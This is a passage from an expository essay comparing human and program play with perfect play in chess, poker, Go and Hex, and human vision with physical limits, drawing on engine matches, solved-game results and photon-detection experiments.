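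All 126 games played to completion in the 33rd correspondence final were drawn, but the true rate of decisive games could still be above zero. If each game has a probability p of producing a winner, the chance of no winners in n games is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). With 126 games, the true rate could therefore be as high as 2.4%, and a full final of 136 games would then average about three decisive games. Adding the 57 draws from the 34th final lowers the limit to 1.6%.

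This calculation treats the games as independent, which they may not be. Edwards lists the tools that correspondence players share, including databases of millions of games, positions that other users have analysed, tablebases, and the engines Stockfish and Leela. If both players rely on the same engine and its evaluation of a position is wrong, neither will notice the chance to win, and the game will look like a perfect draw.

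Something like this nearly happened in one of Edwards' own games, played after 2014. He and his opponent reached a position for which a published opening manual gave only one continuation. The engines of the time favoured it because it won a pawn, but it led to a drawn ending. Edwards found a rook move, missing from the manual, that led to a winning ending too far ahead for the engines to calculate.

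Engines have improved a lot since then, and Edwards thinks such opportunities have almost disappeared. But when he ran his old correspondence games through modern engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them. The draws in the 33rd final have not yet been checked with an engine much stronger than the ones the players used.

The strongest chess engines now draw nearly all their games against each other, but according to Regan they choose the same move only about 75% of the time, and a single engine often changes its choice when it has longer to search. World champions match an engine's first choice in more than 60% of positions and novices in about 35%. Given how often the engines draw, most of their disagreements can't be mistakes that lose half a point. Many positions probably have several moves that keep the draw. Engines can therefore draw nearly every game while still being far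 from always finding the move that is hardest to answer.

Tablebases are the only part of chess where nobody has to rely on an engine's estimate. They are built in the same way as the checkers databases, and they show whether the player to move wins, draws or loses in any position with seven pieces or fewer. A move is therefore a mistake if and only if it changes that result. An engine's evaluation in pawns can change even when the correct result does not. When Gukesh missed his chance in the tenth game in Geneva, the evaluation changed a great deal, but the position had too many pieces for any tablebase, and the correct result may have been a draw both before and after.

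Counting a player's mistakes in tablebase positions would measure only the end of the game, because tablebases cover positions with at most seven pieces. Players make many of their important decisions while most of the pieces are still on the board, and many games finish before only seven are left. Tablebases have still removed one source of decisive games from correspondence chess, where players can look up the result of a seven-piece ending instead of working it out.

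The longest forced win in the seven-piece tables takes more than 500 moves, though the 50-move rule turns many of the longest wins into draws. In the 32nd final, Edwards had a long plan to force his opponent's pawns forward and believed it would work, but it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. He had to try something else, and the game was a draw.

In the discussion of Uski's test, one participant argued that all these draws amount to an ultra-weak solution of chess, and another replied that there had been no serious attempt at one. In Allis's sense the second participant is right, because even an ultra-weak solution requires a proof. The experts may well be right that perfect play leads to a draw, as they were with checkers and Othello. But it remains possible that White has a forced win that no engine can find, in which case each of the 126 draws in the 33rd final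 contains at least one mistake.

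## Handicap chess and poker: winning more than perfect play guarantees

A chess player who starts without a rook will almost certainly lose to a perfect opponent, whatever moves they choose. A perfect player in that position therefore has no reason to prefer one move to another, even if one of them gives away the queen. Against people, however, some of these moves are better than others because they create problems that most people fail to solve, so a player who knows how people go wrong has good reason to choose carefully.

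In chess, a player who starts without a rook is giving "rook odds". Nobody has proved that the side with the extra rook can always win. If it can, the player giving odds draws or wins only if the opponent makes a mistake. Poker has the same difference between play that cannot be beaten and play that wins the most, and researchers can measure it there.

### Why ordinary engines play badly at odds

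Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself. To choose a move, it visits possible future positions one at a time, and a neural network estimates how good each one is. The search increasingly concentrates on the moves that have turned out best for the player making them. This works well in normal chess, but in handicap games it makes the engine pass up its best chances, because a trap that depends on the opponent missing one reply looks worthless once the search has found that reply.

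Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured this in games at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Joshi's search handles the program's own moves as usual. It handles the opponent's moves as usual only for a small, fixed number of visits. After that, it keeps spreading visits over the possible replies in the same proportions, however good or bad those replies turn out to be.

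Suppose a trap wins the game if the opponent plays the natural reply and loses it if the opponent finds an obscure refutation. Of the search's first ten visits, seven go to the natural reply and three to the refutation. An ordinary search soon sends nearly all its visits to the refutation, and the trap's value falls to zero. Joshi's search keeps sending seven visits in ten to the natural reply, so the trap's value stays at 0.7 points. Joshi reports that this change raised the Leela odds programs' rating against people online by about 150 points.

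Playing for mistakes leads an engine to choose worse moves against a strong opponent. Joshi also had the engine play normal chess against itself, in sets of 100 games. With ordinary search, most games were draws. When the search fixed the proportions after about five visits, roughly half the games had a winner, because both sides were choosing moves that are good only against a weaker opponent.

### Training a program to expect human mistakes

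The odds programs grew out of a setting called contempt, which Lc0 (2023) added to the engine. The user enters how much stronger the engine is than its opponent, and the engine adjusts its estimated chances of a win, draw or loss to match. The setting produced reasonable play with up to a rook and a knight missing. It worked badly when a bishop was missing, and Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) explains that the network seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishop were still there.

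Volunteers then trained networks specifically for odds games. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who tunes the programs and runs them on his home computers, describes the process in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. A Leela network plays a piece down against a network trained to imitate strong human players, and the two never swap colours. The new network therefore learns to play at odds with one colour and like a person with the other. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the games, adds that this helps the search look for moves that people tend to miss. Training starts from a network that already plays well, so it needs only 100,000 to 500,000 games instead of the millions it would take from scratch.

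The result is an unusual style of play. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler wrote that finding the best moves matters much less at odds than keeping up the tension, even if that means giving up another pawn or two. The programs also avoid exchanging pieces because, as Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4.

### Results against strong players

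Before these networks existed, the best result for an engine giving a knight to grandmasters in games of about 15 minutes a side was Komodo Dragon's three wins, eight draws and ten losses over three matches (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). Leela's programs have done much better. In the table, the seconds are extra time that each player gains with every move.

| Date | Opponent | Handicap | Time per player | Games | Program's score |
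|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 18 | 83% |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 16 | 88% |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 14 | 68% |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 31 | 71% |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s | 34 | 41% |

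Nakamura is one of the strongest players in the world at blitz, chess with only a few minutes a side. He won the first of his 16 games at knight odds, drew two and lost 13. According to Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, this was much better than the 4% that other players from the world's top 50 had scored in 80 games against the same version of the engine, without a win. Nakamura had planned to play only three games, and Kaufman thinks he resigned some of the others too early. Eight weeks later he played 14 games with an extra rook instead of a knight, eight of them as White, and still lost overall, with two wins, five draws and seven losses.

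In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could finish ahead over 30 games in which Leela had no queen and the human had no queenside knight. Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the program scored over 86% in the first 300 games, after which Kaufman gave the humans an extra second per move. Xiong, who has a blitz rating above 2700, won the prize by 20 points to 14 after losing the first day. The next best result at that speed was a 25 to 32 loss by Felix Xie, an International Master, the title just below grandmaster. A second challenge opened on 21 March, with two-knight odds and no extra time per move.

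### The Jerusalem event

Most of these were fast games, but on 29 November 2025, 19 players at a club in Jerusalem played 38 games against the Leela programs with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. In 31 of the games the program started without a rook. It won 18, drew eight and lost five, even though it played at blitz speed on a home computer, with up to 12 games running at once.

The players at rook odds had an average official rating of 2166. The program scored 22 points out of 31 (71%) against them, which gives it a performance rating of 2321, 155 points above their average. Winning with the extra rook took nearly perfect play, according to Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. The website Lichess scores a player's accuracy out of 100 by checking every move with Stockfish, and all five human winners scored at least 97. Some players scored over 90 and lost.

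The same report estimates the rating at which a person would break even in long games: about 2400 with an extra rook and 2600 with an extra knight. These are rough figures from the maintainer who ran the programs, for several reasons:

- Thirty-one games are few. If they were independent, the 95% range for the performance rating would run from about 2220 to 2460.
- Twelve of the 17 people who played at rook odds were aged between 12 and 23. Young players often improve faster than their ratings, so the program may have done better than 2321 suggests.
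- The program often allowed an early draw by repetition when the opening went badly, and weaker players tended to accept. Against players with titles its performance was higher, at 2417, but over only 17 games.
- The event included just two games at knight odds. Leela won both, one of them against the highest-rated player there, so the figure of 2600 rests mainly on experience from other games.

The project's estimates also differ from each other. In 2024, Lc0 valued a knight at 3 points and a rook at 4.6, with each point worth about 70 rating points, which puts knight and rook odds about 110 rating points apart. The later estimate puts them 200 apart.

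The program does much better in faster games. Since February 2025 it had played 59 games at rook odds against players from the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes each and two seconds a move, and its performance rating was 2909, almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. In an online discussion of the queen-for-knight challenge, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz proves little, because people overlook simple things at that speed. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, accepted that a program's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games, but replied that titled players rarely play long games for small prizes and that cheating is harder to detect in long games.

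The programs' online records probably overstate their strength too. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* gives several reasons: players who start to win often stop or choose a larger handicap, players in general copy the program's fast pace, and they resign early because the games don't affect their ratings. Its rough guess is that ratings estimated from these games are a couple of hundred points too high.

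If the figure of 2600 is right, Carlsen, rated 2840, would score about 80% in long games with an extra knight. The odds programs are strong enough to beat many masters in long games, but the best humans should still be able to use the extra knight.

The games also measure human headroom. If an extra rook wins by force, a person playing perfectly would score one point per game. The players in Jerusalem scored 0.29, leaving a gap of 0.71. The gap would probably have been larger against a program with a better model of their mistakes.

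### Exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between unbeatable and profitable play. A player who chooses each throw at random, a third of the time each, breaks even on average against everybody. This is an equilibrium strategy, meaning that no opponent can profit against it on average. It also only breaks even against somebody who always throws rock, whom a player could beat every time by throwing paper. But a player who always throws paper risks losing every time if the opponent switches to scissors.

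The exploitability of a strategy is how much a perfectly chosen opponent could win against it on average, after allowing for any advantage in moving first. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win is worth one point and a loss minus one, choosing each move at random with equal probability has an exploitability of 0, and always throwing paper has an exploitability of 1. Throwing rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always throws paper wins half the games and loses a quarter.

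Poker players must also mix their actions. A player who never bluffs reveals a strong hand with every bet, and one who bluffs constantly loses money to anyone who keeps calling. Unlike the random strategy in rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium strategy in poker wins from weak players, because errors such as folding good hands cost them money against it. But it wins less than a strategy designed to exploit those errors.

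*StratFormer* (2026) explains that the strategy that wins most from a particular opponent can itself be highly exploitable if the model of that opponent is wrong. The possible gain also depends on the opponent. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a program trained to exploit weak play in very small poker games. The program gained most against players who bet and bluffed recklessly, and almost nothing against cautious ones, who left little to exploit.

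### Cepheus and limit hold'em

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares five others, which the dealer reveals in stages between rounds of betting. Each hand begins with compulsory bets, the larger of which is called the big blind. Researchers usually measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. In the limit version, the rules fix the size of every bet.

In 2015 Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had "essentially weakly solved" limit hold'em for two players. Their program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. It learned by playing against itself. At each decision, it kept a running total, called regret, of how much better each action would have done than its actual strategy, and then chose actions with more regret more often. After 1,579 passes through the whole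 game, which took 68.5 days on about 4,800 processor cores, hardly any regret remained.

"Essentially" here means that even a lifetime of the best possible play against Cepheus could not reliably show that its strategy is imperfect. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of one hand typically varies by about five big blinds, so luck still shifts the average over that many hands. To be ahead 95% of the time, the player would need an edge of 1.64 × 5 / √61,000,000, or about one thousandth of a big blind per hand. Cepheus gives away slightly less than that.

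The calculation also showed that the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. This advantage cancels out because the players take turns as dealer.

Over two years, visitors to Cepheus's website played about 3.6 million hands against it and lost an average of 170 thousandths of a big blind per hand. To separate skill from luck, the researchers ranked the 821 people who had played at least 500 hands on half of their hands, then measured them on the other half. The top fifth still lost 87 thousandths per hand. For comparison, professionals often aim to win about 50 thousandths per hand from a weaker player.

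These visitors were probably not the best players in the world. Professionals narrowly beat an earlier program, Polaris, in 2007 and narrowly lost to it in 2008. Both versions of Polaris lost to Cepheus by less than 31 thousandths per hand. The best humans may therefore have been only a few tens of thousandths per hand behind Cepheus. This estimate is loose because a player who does well against one opponent may do badly against another.

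The earlier programs also show that match results can hide large weaknesses. The leading ones beat each other by tiny margins and lost only slowly to Cepheus, yet many of them would have lost heavily to an opponent using the best strategy against them. A 2009 program did better against Cepheus than its predecessor but was more exploitable.

### Libratus and no-limit hold'em

In the no-limit version, players can bet any amount up to everything they have. This raises the number of decision points from about 10^14 to 10^161, so nobody can compute a complete strategy as the Cepheus team did for the limit version. Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus, described in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, first computed a strategy for a simplified game with fewer bet sizes and similar hands grouped together. During play, it worked out a more detailed strategy for the later part of each hand.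 Overnight, it computed responses to the bet sizes that its opponents had used most among those left out of the simplified game.

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game. It won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand and beat each of them individually. Brown and Sandholm put the statistical significance at 99.98%. The professionals shared a prize of $200,000, partly according to how well each did.

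Libratus made almost no attempt to exploit its opponents. It used their bets only to decide which gaps in its strategy to fill, and filled them with moves meant to work against anybody. Its 147-point margin therefore shows how much the professionals lost to a program designed to be unbeatable. A program built to exploit them might have won more, at the risk of losing to an opponent who adapted.

Nobody knows how exploitable Libratus was, because the full game is too large for the calculation. Brown and Sandholm could measure exploitability only in smaller versions of poker. In one of them, their method of answering unexpected bets cut exploitability from 1,465 thousandths per hand to 119.

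Programs have continued to improve. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) report in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* that their company's program, which also aims at an equilibrium, beat Slumbot, the winner of a 2018 computer competition, by 194 thousandths per hand. All the general-purpose language models they tested played far worse than the company's program. Two months later, Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, gave language models detailed poker rules to guide their decisions, without further training. With these rules, GPT-5.5 lost to GTO Wizard's program by 57 thousandths per hand, much less than Slumbot did.

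### What each measurement compares

| Measurement | Result | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability of Cepheus | Under 1 thousandth of a big blind per hand | A program with the ceiling |
| Losses to Cepheus, top fifth of regular visitors | 87 thousandths per hand | People with a nearly perfect player |
| Libratus against professionals | 147 thousandths per hand | People with a stronger player that may be far from perfect |
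| Leela at rook odds in Jerusalem | Performance rating of 2321 | A handicapped program with people |
| Human score in the same games | 0.29 points out of 1 | People with the ceiling, if the extra rook wins by force |

The table doesn't show the most a program could win from a particular person. To calculate that, researchers would have to know what the person would do in every situation, and they don't know this even for limit hold'em, where they have almost exactly the equilibrium strategy. The Leela odds programs learned from imitations of strong human players in general. A program that studied one person's past games might find more mistakes to exploit, but how many more is unknown.

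## Go and Hex: how the ceiling moves as the board grows

The rules of Go and Hex work on a board of any size. Perfect play is easy to find on a tiny board, but nobody knows it for the standard sizes. Researchers can therefore enlarge the board one step at a time and see at what size players start to fall short of perfect play.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points where the lines of a grid cross. The standard board has 19 lines each way, or 361 points. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Under Chinese scoring, each player counts the points their stones occupy or surround at the end of the game. Black moves first, so White gets a bonus called komi, about 7.5 points on a full-size board. The half point rules out ties.

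### Small Go boards

Solving a Go board means finding how many points Black wins by if both sides play perfectly. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) does this with two proofs for most boards. On the 5 × 6 board, the program proved that Black wins with a komi of 3.5 and White wins with a komi of 4.5, so Black's margin under perfect play is 4 points.

| Board | Points on the board | Black's perfect margin | Search steps | Time on one 192-thread machine |
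|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 8 | 24 | 24 | 1.8 billion | 1 minute |
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 25 | 2 billion | 1.3 minutes |
| 3 × 9 | 27 | 5 | 15 billion | 9 minutes |
| 4 × 7 | 28 | 12 | 82 billion | 55 minutes |
| 5 × 6 | 30 | 4 | 1,550 billion | 19 hours |

On the 5 × 5 board, Black can start in the centre and capture everything. With one more row, White can keep some stones alive, and Black's margin falls from 25 points to 4.

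The margin also depends on small details of the rules. Without some restriction, two players could capture and recapture the same stone forever. An earlier solver, MIGOS, used a ban on immediate recapture, which a player could lift by passing. It found that Black wins all 28 points on the 4 × 7 board. Kharma and Schintke used the stricter rule that no move may recreate any earlier position of the whole board. Under that rule Black can never make one crucial recapture, so a White group survives and the margin drops to 12.

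The work needed to solve Go grows about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board. *Expected Work Search* (2024) gave the first solution of 5 × 5 under the stricter rule, which took 5.25 hours with six processes. Kharma and Schintke needed 16 minutes with six threads, partly because they had better hardware. Because the work grows so fast, a twentyfold speed-up allows only three or four more points. Kharma and Schintke estimate that 6 × 6 would take at least 50 days on their machine. If the trend continued, even at the slower rate of tenfold for every three points, 19 × 19 would need about 10^110 times as much work as 5 × 6.

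The computer solution of the 30-point 5 × 6 board proved all the earlier human solutions wrong, according to contributors to the online discussion *Largest solved go board?*. Strong players, including some professionals, claimed to have solved 7 × 7 by 1989, but Erik van der Werf, who wrote MIGOS, noted in the mailing-list thread *7x7 Go is weakly solved* (2015) that such claims were never strict proofs. The KataGo project, which develops an open-source engine, publishes large books of opening analysis for 6 × 6 and 7 × 7, but these are the engine's judgements, not proofs.

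### Hex and the cost of perfect play

The proof that the first player can always win at Hex doesn't give a winning strategy. According to *Quixo Is Solved* (2020), the largest board with a known winning strategy at the time was 10 × 10, one size smaller than the original 11 × 11.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measures how much computing a program needs to reach perfect play in Hex. Researchers had already found that language and image models improve predictably with more computing on a fixed problem. Jones also varied the size of the problem.

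Jones used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns from games against itself, as Leela's did. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The smallest had one layer of one neuron and the largest eight layers of 1,024. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training and had them play each other in about 700 million games. An older program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so Jones set perfect play at an Elo rating of 0 and rated everything else below it. The best networks were level with MoHex over 128 games.

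Strength followed the same curve on every board. With very little training, a network played no better than chance. After that, its rating climbed by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in computing. Once it reached perfect play the curve went flat, and more computing added nothing. Jones's formula for the climb, with rounded figures, is

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × n − 4400

where C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training and n is the width of the board. Each extra row and column costs 430 points. To win them back, log₁₀(C) has to rise by 430/510, or 0.84, so the network needs about seven times as much computing. By the same formula, perfect play takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations on a 3 × 3 board and 1.6 × 10^16 on a 9 × 9 board, more than 100,000 times as many.

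The formula also shows headroom appearing for a player who doesn't change. These are the figures for the best network that 10^14 operations can train:

| Board | Rating below perfect play | Expected score against a perfect player |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 or smaller | 0 | 50% |
| 7 × 7 | 270 | 17% |
| 8 × 8 | 700 | 1.7% |
| 9 × 9 | 1,130 | 0.15% |

Someone who tested this network only on boards up to 6 × 6 would conclude that more computing was useless.

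In the climbing part of the curve, a network with twice as much computing power as its opponent wins about two games in three. Jones noticed that the odds are the same in a simple contest where each player draws random numbers in proportion to their computing power and the highest number wins. Jones treated this similarity as a coincidence unless it also appeared in other games.

The fits from small boards predicted the results on larger ones well up to 9 × 9, the largest board on which MoHex could supply a perfect opponent. Training to perfect play on that board took a little under three hours on one graphics card. If the factor of seven held up to 19 × 19, the same card would need roughly 100,000 years, but no experiment has tested the factor that far.

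Neumann and Gros later found similar curves in Connect Four and Pentago, where strength also rose steadily with network size (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024). Anyone with a fixed budget can therefore predict which network size will play best.

### The gap on the full board

The best human Go players now need a head start against the best engines. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) values two stones at about 17 points.

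In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with two extra stones. He resigned the first after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*), won the second by 4.5 points (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*) and won the third by 11.5. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) puts his lead before the first move of the third game at 18.5 points. If that figure holds for all three games, he gave up 14 points in the second, 7 in the third and more than 18.5 in the first.

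The conditions favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. KataGo also has a handicap mode, which it learned from games in which one copy searched more than the other. The mode makes it play more aggressively against weaker opponents, much as the Leela programs do in chess. The Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed in *go lives*, thinks this mode was off or turned down for the match. The sponsors are considering a stronger setting for next year.

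Professionals do much worse in quick games. Morse says that FineArt, another engine, wins about 90% of its games against them with the same two-stone handicap and a minute per move. The professionals' 10% score puts them about 380 Elo points behind, even with the two stones. An open test in April 2026 used larger handicaps and gave each player only five minutes, plus three 30-second periods. *Code Name*, a forum thread (xela, 2026), reports that the professionals lost the only game at three stones, won the only one at four, won one of three at five, and won both at six. Seven games are too few to establish the break-even handicap, especially since one of the losses was on time.

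Professionals used to speculate about how many handicap stones they would need against God, meaning a perfect player. A member of the same forum recalls Go Seigen, one of the great players of the twentieth century, saying that the result would be uncertain with two stones, that he would be quite sure of winning with three, and that he could bet his life on it with four. No one in the thread gives a source.

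To compare this with the match in Seoul, we also need an estimate of how far KataGo is from perfect play. Morse thinks a perfect player who didn't know KataGo's particular weaknesses would gain less than a full stone (about 14 points) on it, and probably no more than komi. Adding up to 14 points to the 7 to 18.5 or more that Shin lost puts him very roughly 10 to 35 points behind perfect play. Three stones are worth a little over 30 points by Morse's reckoning. Go Seigen's guess therefore looks reasonable for the best player of 2026 in a slow game, but too confident for professionals in fast games, who rarely beat an imperfect program even when given two stones.

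### Why it helps to count points

On a 5 × 5 board with komi of 7.5, Black could lose 17 points through bad moves and still win by half a point, so wins and losses would not distinguish this player from a perfect one. If komi rises to 24.5, Black has to capture every White stone to win. Organisers can adjust komi until results again distinguish players of different strength. In top-level chess, most games are drawn, and the starting position can be changed only in large, uneven steps.

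Measuring play in points also makes it possible to see errors that don't change who wins. Morse says engines usually beat people because people make many small mistakes of perhaps a fifth of a point each, and occasionally one worth three points. At Shin's level, he says, even a one-point mistake is almost severe.

A margin is a fair measure of skill only if both players care about it. AlphaGo chose the moves most likely to win, regardless of the margin, so it often gave up points when it was ahead. KataGo also estimates the score and takes it into account when choosing a move. In the third game, Shin sometimes gave up points deliberately to simplify the position, so counting all 7 points he lost as errors overstates his headroom.

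### What people learned from the engines

Some of the headroom that AlphaGo revealed was within human reach. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) uses a superhuman engine to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions became significantly better after AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016. The paper concludes that innovations spread from machines to people and prompted the players to develop new ideas of their own.

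The measure has a weakness, because an engine grades players who have been studying with other engines since 2016. If the engines share a purely stylistic preference, players who copy it will seem to improve. Shin's second game against KataGo is more direct evidence. He steered the game into a long, complicated corner sequence he had memorised, with answers he had learned from KataGo itself. The engine doesn't store such sequences and, in Morse's view, predicted that a human would go wrong in the complications. The sequence also filled a large part of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up.

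### Beating an engine without playing well

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo. They won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. They did not play Go well, but they lured KataGo into serious blunders. Its best-known weakness was misjudging groups of stones that form a ring.

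People could copy the method unaided. Choi, in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, reported in 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, had used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo. Pelrine beat an engine that beats every top professional, but nobody would expect him to beat those professionals. An Elo rating can't describe this because, as Jones points out, the scale assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

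An engine can be trained on the positions it gets wrong, but Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness remained even in versions of KataGo trained against their attack. Developers have continued the training since then, and Morse says the ring trick no longer works on the current version. He is sure that other weaknesses exist and thinks many would be hard for people to understand.

The original attack also worked on other superhuman engines without further training. Engines can therefore share a blind spot that games between them may never reveal. Morse's estimate that KataGo is within a stone of perfect play relies partly on how narrowly the top engines beat each other. A perfect player who also knew KataGo's weaknesses might win by far more than 14 points.

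## Sight and hearing: human senses against physical limits and instruments

Some limits on sight and hearing can be calculated from physics, whereas Go players can only guess how far they are from perfect play. Light arrives in whole photons, heat keeps air and tissue in random motion, and every lens blurs the image it forms. Researchers have measured the faintest lights and sounds that people can detect and compared them with these limits.

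### Photons, heat and blur

The faintest possible flash of the blue-green light that the eye sees best in the dark is a single photon, which carries about 3.9 × 10^−19 joules. Ordinary lamps emit photons at random moments, so flashes of the same nominal brightness contain different numbers of photons. If the average is three, about one flash in twenty contains none, and even a perfect detector would miss it.

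Random thermal motion can imitate a signal in the eye or ear. Physicists measure its energy in units of kT, Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature, which is about 4 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. *The physics of hearing* (2014) gives the energy of a blue-green photon as over 95 kT and the energy needed to trigger a light-sensitive molecule in the eye as almost 55 kT. A photon therefore triggers the molecule easily, while heat almost never does. Sound has no smallest packet of comparable energy, so a sound can be faint enough to get lost among thermal movements.

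The blur comes from diffraction. Light spreads when it passes through an opening, so even a perfect lens turns a point into a small disc. Two points start to merge when the angle between them, in radians, falls below

θ = 1.22 × λ / D

where λ is the wavelength and D the width of the opening. For green light (550 nanometres) and a pupil 3 millimetres wide, θ is 0.00022 radians, or 0.77 arcminutes, an arcminute being a sixtieth of a degree. People with normal eyesight can make out details about one arcminute apart, which is close to the limit for a pupil of that size.

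### The dimmest visible flash

In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne published the best-known measurement of the dimmest light people can see. Their observers waited in the dark until their eyes had adapted, then said whether they saw each small, brief flash. The flashes fell 20 degrees from the centre of gaze, where there are many rods, the cells people use to see at night. The four main observers needed between 54 and 148 photons per flash at the front of the eye to see 60% of the flashes.

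Most of those photons reflect off the eye, are absorbed elsewhere in it or pass straight through the retina. Reichardt's *Quantum Sensitivity of Light Receptors in the Compound Eye of the Fly* reports that the rods absorb at most 5 to 14 of them. These photons are spread over about 500 rods. If seven photons land at random among 500 rods, the chance that any rod catches two is about 4%. The observers still saw the flashes, so a single photon must be enough to make a rod respond. Decades later, researchers recorded responses to single photons directly from the rods of toads and monkeys.

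The losses inside the eye are hard to measure, so Hecht's team also used a method that doesn't depend on them, which Bialek (2002), in *Thinking about the brain*, sets out. Suppose an observer sees a flash whenever at least K photons take effect. Because that number varies at random, the observer will see some flashes of a given brightness and miss others. The larger K is, the more sharply the share of flashes seen rises with brightness:

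| Photons needed (K) | Half the reference brightness | Reference brightness | Twice the reference brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% seen | 54% seen | 87% seen |
| 6 | 8% seen | 55% seen | 98% seen |

If more light is lost in the eye, every flash has to be brighter, but the curve is just as steep. The observers' curves fitted a K of 5 to 7. In the Netherlands, van der Velden used the same method at about the same time and found a K of 2.

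Horace Barlow later attributed the difference to false signals. Heat occasionally triggers a light-sensitive molecule, and the rod responds just as it would to a photon. Each rod contains about 100 million such molecules, and *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors*, a review of the research that followed Hecht, gives the rate in primates as 0.006 false signals per second per rod. Five hundred rods therefore produce about three a second. Hecht's team included blank trials and wanted observers who never reported a flash that was not there, so their observers needed several signals at once before reporting a flash. Van der Velden accepted some false reports, so his observers could respond to fewer signals. In later experiments that let observers report flashes they were less sure of, people detected flashes with a third of Hecht's average of 90 photons, or fewer.

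Later studies listed in the same review found average thresholds between 43 and 110 photons, but participants in *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye* needed between 181 and 3,051 photons to see half the flashes. The person who needed the most reported considerable visual fatigue.

### Seeing a single photon

A rod responds to a single photon, but a person may still not notice it. An ordinary lamp cannot show whether people do, because the number of photons in any given flash is unknown. In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (2016), Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues used a crystal that occasionally splits one photon into two. One photon of the pair went to the observer's eye and the other to a camera, so the researchers could later pick out the trials in which exactly one photon had been sent toward the eye.

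The observers were three men in their twenties. They spent at least 35 minutes in the dark before each session, and during it they bit on a bar to keep their heads still. Each trial had two moments, 0.8 seconds apart and each marked by a sound, and a photon could come at only one of them. The observer chose which, then rated his confidence from 1 to 3.

Of 30,767 trials, 2,420 contained a single photon. The observers chose correctly in 51.6% of these, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Luck alone would produce a score that high about one time in 18. When they gave the highest confidence rating, they were right 60% of the time, which luck would produce about one time in 1,000. In trials where the camera detected nothing, they scored 50.5%, too close to 50% to suggest they were using some other cue.

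Even a perfect observer would have scored only slightly higher. The researchers estimate that about 6% of the photons produced a signal in the retina, after losses in the apparatus and the eye. Somebody who recognised every signal and guessed on the other trials would score 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.5, or 53%. The observers achieved about half of this possible 3-point gain over chance, but the standard error was one percentage point, so the true share could be far higher or lower.

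The evidence is weak because none of the three men had a statistically significant result alone, and the 60% figure rests on a small share of the trials. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* cites another study with a single-photon source, which concluded that people detect almost no single photons. The paper suggests that this is because one pathway in the retina eliminates almost all single-photon signals before they reach the brain. This would also remove most false signals, which are identical to the real ones. In an ordinary flash test, Tinsley's observers needed 73 photons on average, similar to other people.

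### The quietest audible sound

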